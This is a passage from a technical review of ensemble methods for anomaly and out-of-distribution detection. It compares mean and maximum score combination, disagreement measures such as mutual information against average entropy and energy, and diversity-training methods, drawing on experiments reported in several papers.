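Averaging members' scores works well when most members give an anomaly a somewhat raised score, because their separate errors cancel. Taking the maximum works better when only a few members can detect the anomaly. Aggarwal and Sathe, in *Model Combination Methods for Outlier Ensembles*, relate the choice to bias and variance. Averaging mainly reduces variance, while taking the maximum can reduce bias because it ignores members that lack the relevant features. However, the maximum also picks out the largest random errors.

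Suppose an ensemble has ten members, and each gives healthy readings independent, normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One fault affects a feature that only one member received, so that member gives it an average score of 6 and the other nine score it as healthy. Every member gives a second, weaker fault an average score of 1.5. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.74 for the members' mean score and 3.09 for their maximum score.

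| Fault | Detected by the mean | Detected by the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of 6 from one member, 0 from the others | 33% | 99.8% |
| Average score of 1.5 from all ten members | 99% | 44% |

The nine uninformed members lower the first fault's mean score to 0.6, which is below the threshold. For the second fault, an average of 1.5 across ten members is unusual enough to detect, although a single score of 1.5 among ten random scores is not. Feature bagging is more likely to produce the first situation and subsampling the second, because every subsampling member receives all the features.

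In practice the mean is hard to improve on. In their chapter on variance reduction, Aggarwal and Sathe tried combination methods meant to be more stable than the mean. Most gave no significant improvement and many did worse, although the differences were too small to be conclusive.

### What do experiments from 2026 show?

Szalai and Horváth varied ensemble size, sample size and the share of features one at a time. Their detector, RIFT, links all the points by a minimum spanning tree, the set of connections with the smallest total length. It applies the gap formula to those connections, so for a single feature it gives the same result as an infinite isolation forest. The exact version builds one tree from all the data, while the ensemble version builds many, each from a random sample of points and, optionally, a random subset of features.

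The researchers ran each setting 100 times on five data sets. The table shows average AUROCs for the exact version and for ensembles of 100 trees.

| Data set | Exact version | 4 points, all features | 256 points, all features | 256 points, 60% of features | 256 points, 20% of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid disease | 0.887 | 0.865 | 0.888 | 0.877 | 0.840 |
| Gamma-ray telescope | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.689 |
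| Mammography | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.859 | 0.867 | 0.848 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.845 | 0.820 | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0.843 |
| Satellite images | 0.692 | 0.611 | 0.677 | 0.676 | 0.675 |

Tiny samples helped only on the mammography data. This fits the masking explanation, because those data contain many nearly identical anomalies. On the satellite images, samples of four points lowered the AUROC by 0.066, probably because such small samples miss too much of the data's structure.

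Sampling features made less difference at most settings. It raised the average AUROC by 0.008 on mammography and 0.003 on digits, which Szalai and Horváth attribute to leaving out noisy features. The gain on mammography is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, 0.022, so an engineer who builds a single ensemble cannot rely on it. Using too few features did more harm. The AUROC on digits fell to 0.744 with 10% of the features. On the thyroid data, it fell by 0.048 with 20%, which leaves each tree only one of the six features.

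Adding trees made the results more repeatable but barely changed the average AUROC. On the thyroid data, the average was 0.888 with both four and 256 trees, while the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.004 to 0.001. The lack of improvement suggests that nearly all the trees shared the remaining errors.

The researchers also compared 13 detectors on the smaller data sets in ADBench, a collection of benchmarks for anomaly detection. RIFT's ensemble, which used all the features in this test, had an average AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.756 for an isolation forest. LOF came last with 0.648, although it did much better on some data sets, including one of printed letters, where it reached 0.896 and the isolation forest 0.636. These gaps are larger than most of the effects of sampling, so choosing a suitable base detector can matter more than choosing whether to sample points or features.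 An ensemble that improves on LOF may still be worse than a single detector of another kind.

Such averages depend on how the benchmarks were built. Researchers make many of them from classification data by treating one class as the anomalies. Aggarwal notes that such a class often lies towards the edge of the data, which favours detectors that look for extreme values. A benchmark with more anomalies in the interior could produce a different ranking.

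*UNAD+* (Alzubi and Stahl, 2026) uses bagging to detect unknown network attacks. It trains 50 LOF detectors and 50 isolation forests, each on a bootstrap sample of normal traffic. The detectors vote, which avoids combining incompatible scores, and those that did better on validation data get more weight. In an earlier version with equal weights, a 50–50 tie counted as normal traffic. If all the LOF detectors now vote "attack" with a weight of 0.90 each and all the isolation forests vote "normal" with 0.85 each, the result is "attack", by 45 to 42.5.

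A second classifier then learns from the first stage's correct detections, together with normal traffic. On two benchmarks, the full system achieved F1 scores above 98%, which means it caught most attacks and most of its alarms were correct. But the second classifier trains on examples of the attacks, so they are no longer OOD for it, and the validation weights also require labels. The experiment shows that bagged detectors can be useful as the first stage of a larger system, but it does not test whether sampling points works better than sampling features.

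## Does more disagreement mean better detection?

More disagreement does not reliably mean better detection. In tests on large image networks, the ensemble members' average uncertainty detected unknown classes better than their disagreement did. Diversity can still help, because when members make errors on different inputs, averaging their scores offsets those errors. Researchers have also trained members to disagree on unfamiliar inputs, which can make disagreement a good detection score but may greatly reduce accuracy.

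### How well does disagreement detect unknown classes?

Xia and Bouganis computed several scores from their five ResNet-50 networks, which were trained on 200 ImageNet classes, and compared the scores on nine sets of OOD images.

One of the scores, energy, uses a network's logits, the numbers it computes for each class before it converts them into probabilities. If v(c) is the logit for class c, then

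energy = −log Σ exp(v(c)), summed over the classes c

Familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits and therefore lower energy. Logits of (10, 5) and (5, 0) both give probabilities of about (0.993, 0.007), so the two inputs have the same entropy. Their energies are about −10 and −5, so the second input looks more likely to be out-of-distribution when scored by energy.

The table shows FPR@95 in percent. Xia and Bouganis do not state which version of FPR@95 they use, but lower is better in both versions.

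| Score | Mean of nine sets | Related ImageNet classes | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 62.1 | 82.3 | 59.2 |
| Entropy of the mean | 58.0 | 80.9 | 57.2 |
| Average entropy | 57.5 | 80.4 | 52.3 |
| Mutual information | 78.8 | 84.2 | 90.1 |
| Energy of one network | 47.7 | 82.6 | 46.2 |
| Average energy | 43.4 | 80.5 | 40.1 |

Mutual information, the only pure measure of disagreement in the table, detected unfamiliar inputs less well than the entropy of a single network. The gap is smaller in AUROC, at 83.5% for mutual information and 86.0% for entropy. Disagreement did still carry information about whether an input was unfamiliar.

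The choice of score also mattered more than the number of networks. Replacing entropy with energy lowered a single network's FPR@95 by 14.4 points. Going from one network to five lowered FPR@95 by 4.6 points with average entropy and 4.3 with average energy.

### Why can't unsure members disagree strongly?

Mutual information is high only when the members are fairly confident and favour different classes. Suppose three of five networks are certain that a normal photograph shows a husky, and the other two are certain that it shows a wolf. Their average entropy is zero and their mutual information is 0.97 bits. If a photograph of an unknown object makes each network spread its probability evenly over the same ten classes, the average entropy is 3.3 bits but the mutual information is zero. Mutual information therefore ranks the normal photograph as more suspicious than the unknown object, although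 average entropy ranks them correctly.

The limit on disagreement is strictest with two classes, where total entropy cannot exceed 1 bit. With 200 classes it can reach 7.6 bits, so members can each be uncertain and still disagree if they spread their probability over different groups of classes. But networks trained on the same images probably tend to spread it over the same ones.

The measurements fit this explanation. In the OOD sets that Xia and Bouganis plotted, images with high average entropy had low mutual information. Average entropy also varied much more than mutual information did, so it largely determined the entropy of the mean. This is why average entropy and the entropy of the mean performed almost equally well as scores.

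Mutual information did best on one set, ImageNet-O. Its creators selected images outside the known classes that a trained ResNet classified confidently. Xia and Bouganis hypothesize that their own networks were also more confident on these images and so could disagree strongly. This is plausible because selecting for confident mistakes removes many of the images that entropy would have caught.

### Does disagreement add anything to average uncertainty?

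A weak score can still be useful if it adds information to a stronger one. In 2022, Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement does this. They measured a member's uncertainty as 1 − Σ p(c)², which is zero when one class has all the probability. This measure splits in the same way as entropy:

uncertainty of the mean = average uncertainty + variance

If one member outputs (0.9, 0.1) and another outputs (0.1, 0.9), each output has an uncertainty of 0.18, and their mean has an uncertainty of 0.50. The difference, 0.32, is the variance between the two outputs, summed over both classes.

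If unfamiliarity itself made members disagree, shifted images should produce more variance than familiar ones at the same average uncertainty. Abe and colleagues tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Variance was higher on the shifted data overall, but among images with equal average uncertainty, the difference was usually no more than a few percent or not statistically significant. Some artificial distortions, such as heavy noise, produced larger differences in particular networks, but without a consistent pattern.

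This result is not mathematically inevitable. The researchers also fitted a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty they could compute exactly, to 25 points between 0 and 5. Unlike the network ensembles, it made predictions that varied more on inputs below 0 than on inputs in the training range, even at equal noise levels.

All the shifted test sets contain only known classes, in new photographs, images from another collection or distorted copies, so the experiment does not cover unknown classes. Xia and Bouganis did test unknown classes, with much the same result. At a given average entropy, mutual information was similar on normal and OOD images. Photographs of textures were a partial exception, with slightly higher mutual information, and the entropy of the mean detected them better than average entropy did.

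The two studies seem to differ on whether disagreement rises on unfamiliar data. Their results are consistent if disagreement first rises and then falls as the members' predictions become less certain. When every member predicts the same class with certainty, there is no disagreement. A mild shift in the data lowers their confidence somewhat, and they begin to predict different classes. An image of an unknown class can make all their predictions so uncertain that disagreement falls again.

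Abe and colleagues also examined what disagreement measures, if not unfamiliarity. For any image, the variance equals the ensemble's gain in Brier score over its average member. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one larger network that had about the same Brier score. Both improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, and the correlation between their gains was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newer collection of the same classes. Strong disagreement therefore tends to occur on images that a larger network would also predict better.

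These results apply to deep ensembles. The paper includes dropout only in a separate test of whether ensembles are more accurate on shifted data than their accuracy on familiar data would predict. Neither dropout ensembles nor deep ensembles were. That test does not show how much dropout members disagree at equal uncertainty. The paper does not test decision trees, and Abe and colleagues expect many of their findings to depend on the networks being large enough to fit the training data almost perfectly.

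### Why do ensembles still detect more?

Averaging the entropies of five networks detected more OOD images than one network's entropy did, even though disagreement between the networks was a poor score. Xia and Bouganis explain this by treating OOD detection as binary classification, with each network's entropy as the output of one detector. Averaging helps if the detectors make mistakes on different images, just as averaging cancels errors in ordinary predictions.

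A small example shows how this can happen while disagreement is useless as a score. Two members give each of four images an uncertainty score:

| Image | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Normal B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| OOD C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| OOD D | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.04 |

Each member ranks three of the four pairs of normal and OOD images correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Member 1 wrongly scores B above C, and member 2 wrongly scores A above D. The average of their scores ranks every pair correctly, so its AUROC is 1. The variance of their scores is the same for all four images, so using it to detect OOD images gives an AUROC of 0.5. This ensemble is diverse in that its members make different errors, which averaging corrects, but how much they disagree on an image doesn't indicate whether it is OOD.

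Xia and Bouganis support their explanation with an inequality. If each member's score is rescaled into a probability that the input is OOD, the logarithmic loss of the average probability is never larger than the members' average loss. The inequality does not guarantee a better AUROC or FPR@95, so the measured improvements are stronger evidence.

### Is the mean a better score than the variance?

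In their follow-up on mild anomalies, Jin and colleagues compared the mean and the variance as ways to choose which "normal" readings a human should review. Their theorem in favour of the mean has four steps:

1. Assume that the members' fault probabilities for a reading are independent draws from a beta distribution, a family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β.
2. Assume that α + β has the same value, c, for every reading. The distribution then has a mean of μ = α/c and a variance of μ(1 − μ)/(1 + c).
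3. Take two readings with means μ₁ < μ₂ ≤ 0.5, so that the second should rank as more suspicious. The expected gap between their scores is μ₂ − μ₁ if the score is the mean. If it is the variance, the gap is (μ₂ − μ₁)(1 − μ₁ − μ₂)/(1 + c), which is smaller.
4. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of ranking the two readings wrongly is at most the combined variance of their scores divided by the squared gap.

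Jin and colleagues conclude that the mean is probably more reliable because its gap is larger. This does not follow from upper bounds on the error probabilities. If one probability is at most 6% and another at most 36%, both could still be 1%. The gap also has to be compared with the random variation in the scores, because multiplying every variance by 100 would make the gap 100 times larger without changing the order of the readings.

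Such a comparison can still favour the mean. With 25 members, c = 4, and readings with means of 0.1 and 0.3, the gap between the mean scores is 0.2, or about 4.1 standard deviations of the difference between them. The gap between the variance scores is 0.024, or about 1.7 standard deviations. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, the mean almost never misranks the two readings, while the variance misranks them about 5% of the time. The bounds from step 4 are much looser, at 6% for the mean and 36% for the variance.

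The assumption in step 2 is a more serious problem. It makes the variance a function of the mean, so disagreement adds no information beyond the mean. By a corollary in the paper, both scores rank the readings identically when the ensemble has infinitely many members. The theorem excludes the case in which disagreement would be most useful. For example, suppose all ten members give a healthy reading a fault probability of 0.2, while for a mild fault two members output 1 and eight output 0. Both readings have a mean of 0.2, but their variances are 0 and 0.16.

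Jin and colleagues checked the assumption by fitting beta distributions to the outputs for sample retinal images. A good fit shows that a beta distribution suits the outputs for each image, but not that α + β is constant across images.

Their experiments are stronger evidence for the mean than the theorem is. The mean recovered more of the missed anomalies, and a larger share of the cases it picked were real anomalies. But Tan and colleagues got the opposite result for new types of fault, so disagreement evidently contained information there that the mean lacked.

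### What happens when training rewards differences?

If ordinary members do not disagree in a useful way, an engineer can try to make them differ more by rewarding disagreement during training. In 2023 experiments by Abe and colleagues, such rewards helped most ensembles of small networks and harmed most ensembles of large ones. The researchers also tried penalising disagreement, which left 74% of 149 large-network ensembles as good as before or better but harmed 56% of 82 small-network ensembles.

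They also found that the reward produced strong disagreement mostly on test images that an ordinary ensemble already classified correctly. This suggests a risk of false alarms for a detector. If a reward raises disagreement as much on normal images as on OOD ones, it increases diversity without separating the two groups.

Making members differ without weakening them is safer, but may improve the ensemble only a little. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 ensembles from networks of various designs. When members were equally good, ensembles of mixed designs did slightly better than ensembles of a single design. Using stronger networks helped much more, even though their predictions were more alike. Among ensembles of decision trees, the most diverse did best. All these tests measured classification quality, including on some shifted images, not OOD detection.

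### Do members detect more when they look at different parts of an image?

Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, trained members to rely on different regions of each image. During training, they computed a saliency map for every member, which shows how strongly each region influences that member's output, and penalized the average similarity between the maps. The members still learned to classify every image correctly.

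Their method improved on a plain deep ensemble of five networks in every OOD comparison they reported. But they scored the plain ensemble by its highest average probability and their own by its highest average logit. A further test used the logit score for both, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the method from that of the score. The table shows AUROC in percent for OOD images that differ strongly from the training data.

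| Training data | Plain ensemble, probabilities | Plain ensemble, logits | Diversified ensemble, logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 82.4 |
| ImageNet | 82.7 | 85.8 | 86.0 |

The new score accounts for at least three quarters of each improvement. On ImageNet, the score added 3.1 points and diversification added only 0.2. Diversification helped more on handwritten digits, where it raised the AUROC for similar-looking OOD images from 93.5% to 96.2% without a change in scoring method.

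Using different image regions did not necessarily make the members' predictions differ. On ImageNet, the correlation between members was 93.8% with the saliency penalty and 93.7% without it. Rewarding different output probabilities lowered the correlation to 80.9%, but the members misclassified 34.6% of images instead of 25.4%. With the logit score, this ensemble detected similar-looking OOD images slightly better than the plain ensemble (75.8% against 75.2%) but very different ones worse (84.0% against 85.8%).

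### Do members detect more when they learn different tasks?

Xu and colleagues trained three networks on different tasks. The first learned to predict labels. The second used SimCLR, a method that needs no labels, to learn similar features for two altered copies of the same image. The third used SupCon to learn similar features for images with the same label. Their Multi-Comprehension Ensemble averages the three networks' features and scores an input by its distance to the nearest training examples.

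The table shows the mean FPR@95 on five OOD sets for networks trained on CIFAR-10. FPR@95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. All rows use the same distance score.

| Networks | FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| One trained on labels | 30.8% |
| Three trained on labels | 27.8% |
| Three trained on labels, each with its own 80% sample of the data | 50.9% |
| One trained with SupCon | 11.1% |
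| Three trained with SupCon | 9.3% |
| One of each kind | 5.6% |

The paper lists 10.3% for three SupCon networks, but its five individual results average 9.3%.

Changing the training task helped far more than changing the random initialization. Much of the improvement came from SupCon itself, since one SupCon network did much better than three networks trained on labels. Variety also helped, since two SupCon networks had an FPR@95 of 12.3%, while one SupCon network combined with either of the other kinds had 9.4%.

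Three networks trained on the 80% samples did worse at OOD detection than a single network trained on all the data. This is rare direct evidence on subsampling in OOD detection. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to poorer learning from less data. The drop is surprisingly large for networks that each kept four fifths of the examples, so its exact size may not carry over to other set-ups.

On ImageNet, the average FPR@95 over four OOD sets was 46.4% for three networks trained on labels, 35.7% for three SupCon networks and 30.7% for the mixture, although the mixture did worse than the SupCon networks on one set. On CIFAR-10, the mixture's FPR@95 rose from 5.6% to 23.2% when the researchers replaced the distance score with an energy score.

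This detector never measures disagreement. Its gain came from combining different features. Xu and colleagues also trained a single network to imitate the mixture, and that network kept most of the gain, with an FPR@95 of 8.2%.

### Can training make disagreement a good score?

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, did build a detector that relies on disagreement. Earlier methods trained members to disagree on a separate collection of OOD images. Their method uses difficult training images instead:

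1. Start from one large network pretrained on ImageNet, and give each of five members its own copy of the last two layers. The other layers stay fixed.
2. Train all the members to classify the training images.
3. For each batch of images, pick two members at random and reward them for choosing different classes. Give this reward more weight on images that the ensemble classifies badly.
4. For a new image, take the highest probability that any member gives to each class, and add these values up over the classes.

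If every member is certain, the sum in step 4 is the number of different classes they choose. For five members, it is 1 if they all agree and 5 if they all choose different classes. The paper divides the sum by the number of classes, which does not affect the ranking.

The researchers compared this diversity score with the highest probability in the mean output, where a low value signals an OOD image. The table shows AUROCs for two sets of unknown classes and for known classes under heavy distortion.

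| Ensemble | Score | iNaturalist | OpenImages | Heavy distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Mean output | 0.958 | 0.911 | 0.835 |
| Plain | Diversity | 0.592 | 0.589 | 0.625 |
| Varied training settings | Mean output | 0.969 | 0.923 | 0.861 |
| Varied training settings | Diversity | 0.926 | 0.889 | 0.849 |
| Trained to disagree | Mean output | 0.960 | 0.915 | 0.845 |
| Trained to disagree | Diversity | 0.977 | 0.941 | 0.894 |

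Disagreement was a poor score for the plain ensemble and the best score after the special training, partly because the plain ensemble was a weak baseline. Its members shared all but their last two layers, so they made nearly identical predictions. Varying only the training settings, such as the learning rate, raised the disagreement score's AUROC on iNaturalist from 0.592 to 0.926. The fairer comparison is with the best result from averaging, 0.969, which the special training improved on by 0.008.

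The members of the ensemble that detected unknown classes best predicted an average of 1.36 different classes for a normal image and 4.68 for one from iNaturalist. A disagreement score relies on this kind of gap. However, this ensemble was less accurate on normal images than the plain ensemble, at 82.9% compared with 85.5%.

For distorted images, the best detector was an ensemble whose five members chose five different classes even for normal images. The diversity score still distinguished the two because the members were less confident in their conflicting choices on normal images, where the sum averaged 3.98, than on heavily distorted ones, where it averaged 4.46. The ensemble's accuracy was 1.0%, so an engineer could use it only to flag OOD inputs alongside an ordinary classifier. Rubinstein and colleagues also reported the best ensemble for each kind of OOD test, which an engineer could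 not identify without examples of the OOD inputs.

### What do tests from 2025 and 2026 add?

Newer experiments confirm that detection can fall while diversity rises. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) attaches several final layers to one fixed network and penalises similarity between their outputs. On two networks, detection was best at a moderate penalty of about 0.5. Stronger penalties made the outputs even more diverse, but detection collapsed.

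Training for disagreement has also improved detection with a smaller effect on accuracy. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* presents a method that trains output layers to differ more away from the clean training data, and tests it on satellite photographs. With one type of network, the AUROC of mutual information was 2.1 to 2.7 points higher than with ordinary training on all four OOD sets, while accuracy on clean images stayed similar. The method also beat five separately trained networks on all four sets. With a second type of network, its advantage over five separate networks was small or absent, and the separate networks had the lowest FPR@95 in some tests.

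*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) directly challenges the results on ImageNet. With CIFAR-100 as normal data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, it finds that mutual information is the more informative score for OOD detection. It also reports that a deep ensemble's members disagreed more than those of its own method, but that their disagreement was spread more evenly over normal and OOD images. The amount of disagreement therefore matters less than whether it is concentrated on OOD images.

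Two other studies compare mutual information with other measures of disagreement and find it best for OOD detection. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) finds this with ImageNet, food photographs and CIFAR-10 as normal data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports the same for CIFAR-10, with the caution that the result may depend on the type of shift. These findings are compatible with those of Xia and Bouganis, because mutual information can be the best measure of disagreement and still do worse than average entropy or energy.

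*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects in principle to using disagreement for OOD detection. Disagreement concerns which label is correct, while a detector has to decide whether the input belongs to the training distribution. As training data accumulate, a model can become certain of its label for every input, including OOD inputs.

How far this objection applies depends on whether the members come to agree outside the training range as the data grow. If healthy readings lie between 0 and 1 and severe faults between 4 and 5, more readings in those ranges don't determine where between 1 and 4 the boundary should be. Members could therefore disagree about a mild fault at 2 indefinitely. But trees that always split halfway between the two groups would agree more closely as the data grew, and would soon all call the mild fault normal. For networks, *Deep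 Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* attributes most of the disagreement to randomness in training. More data need not remove that disagreement at the same rate, but the disagreement also need not be larger on the inputs that a detector should flag.
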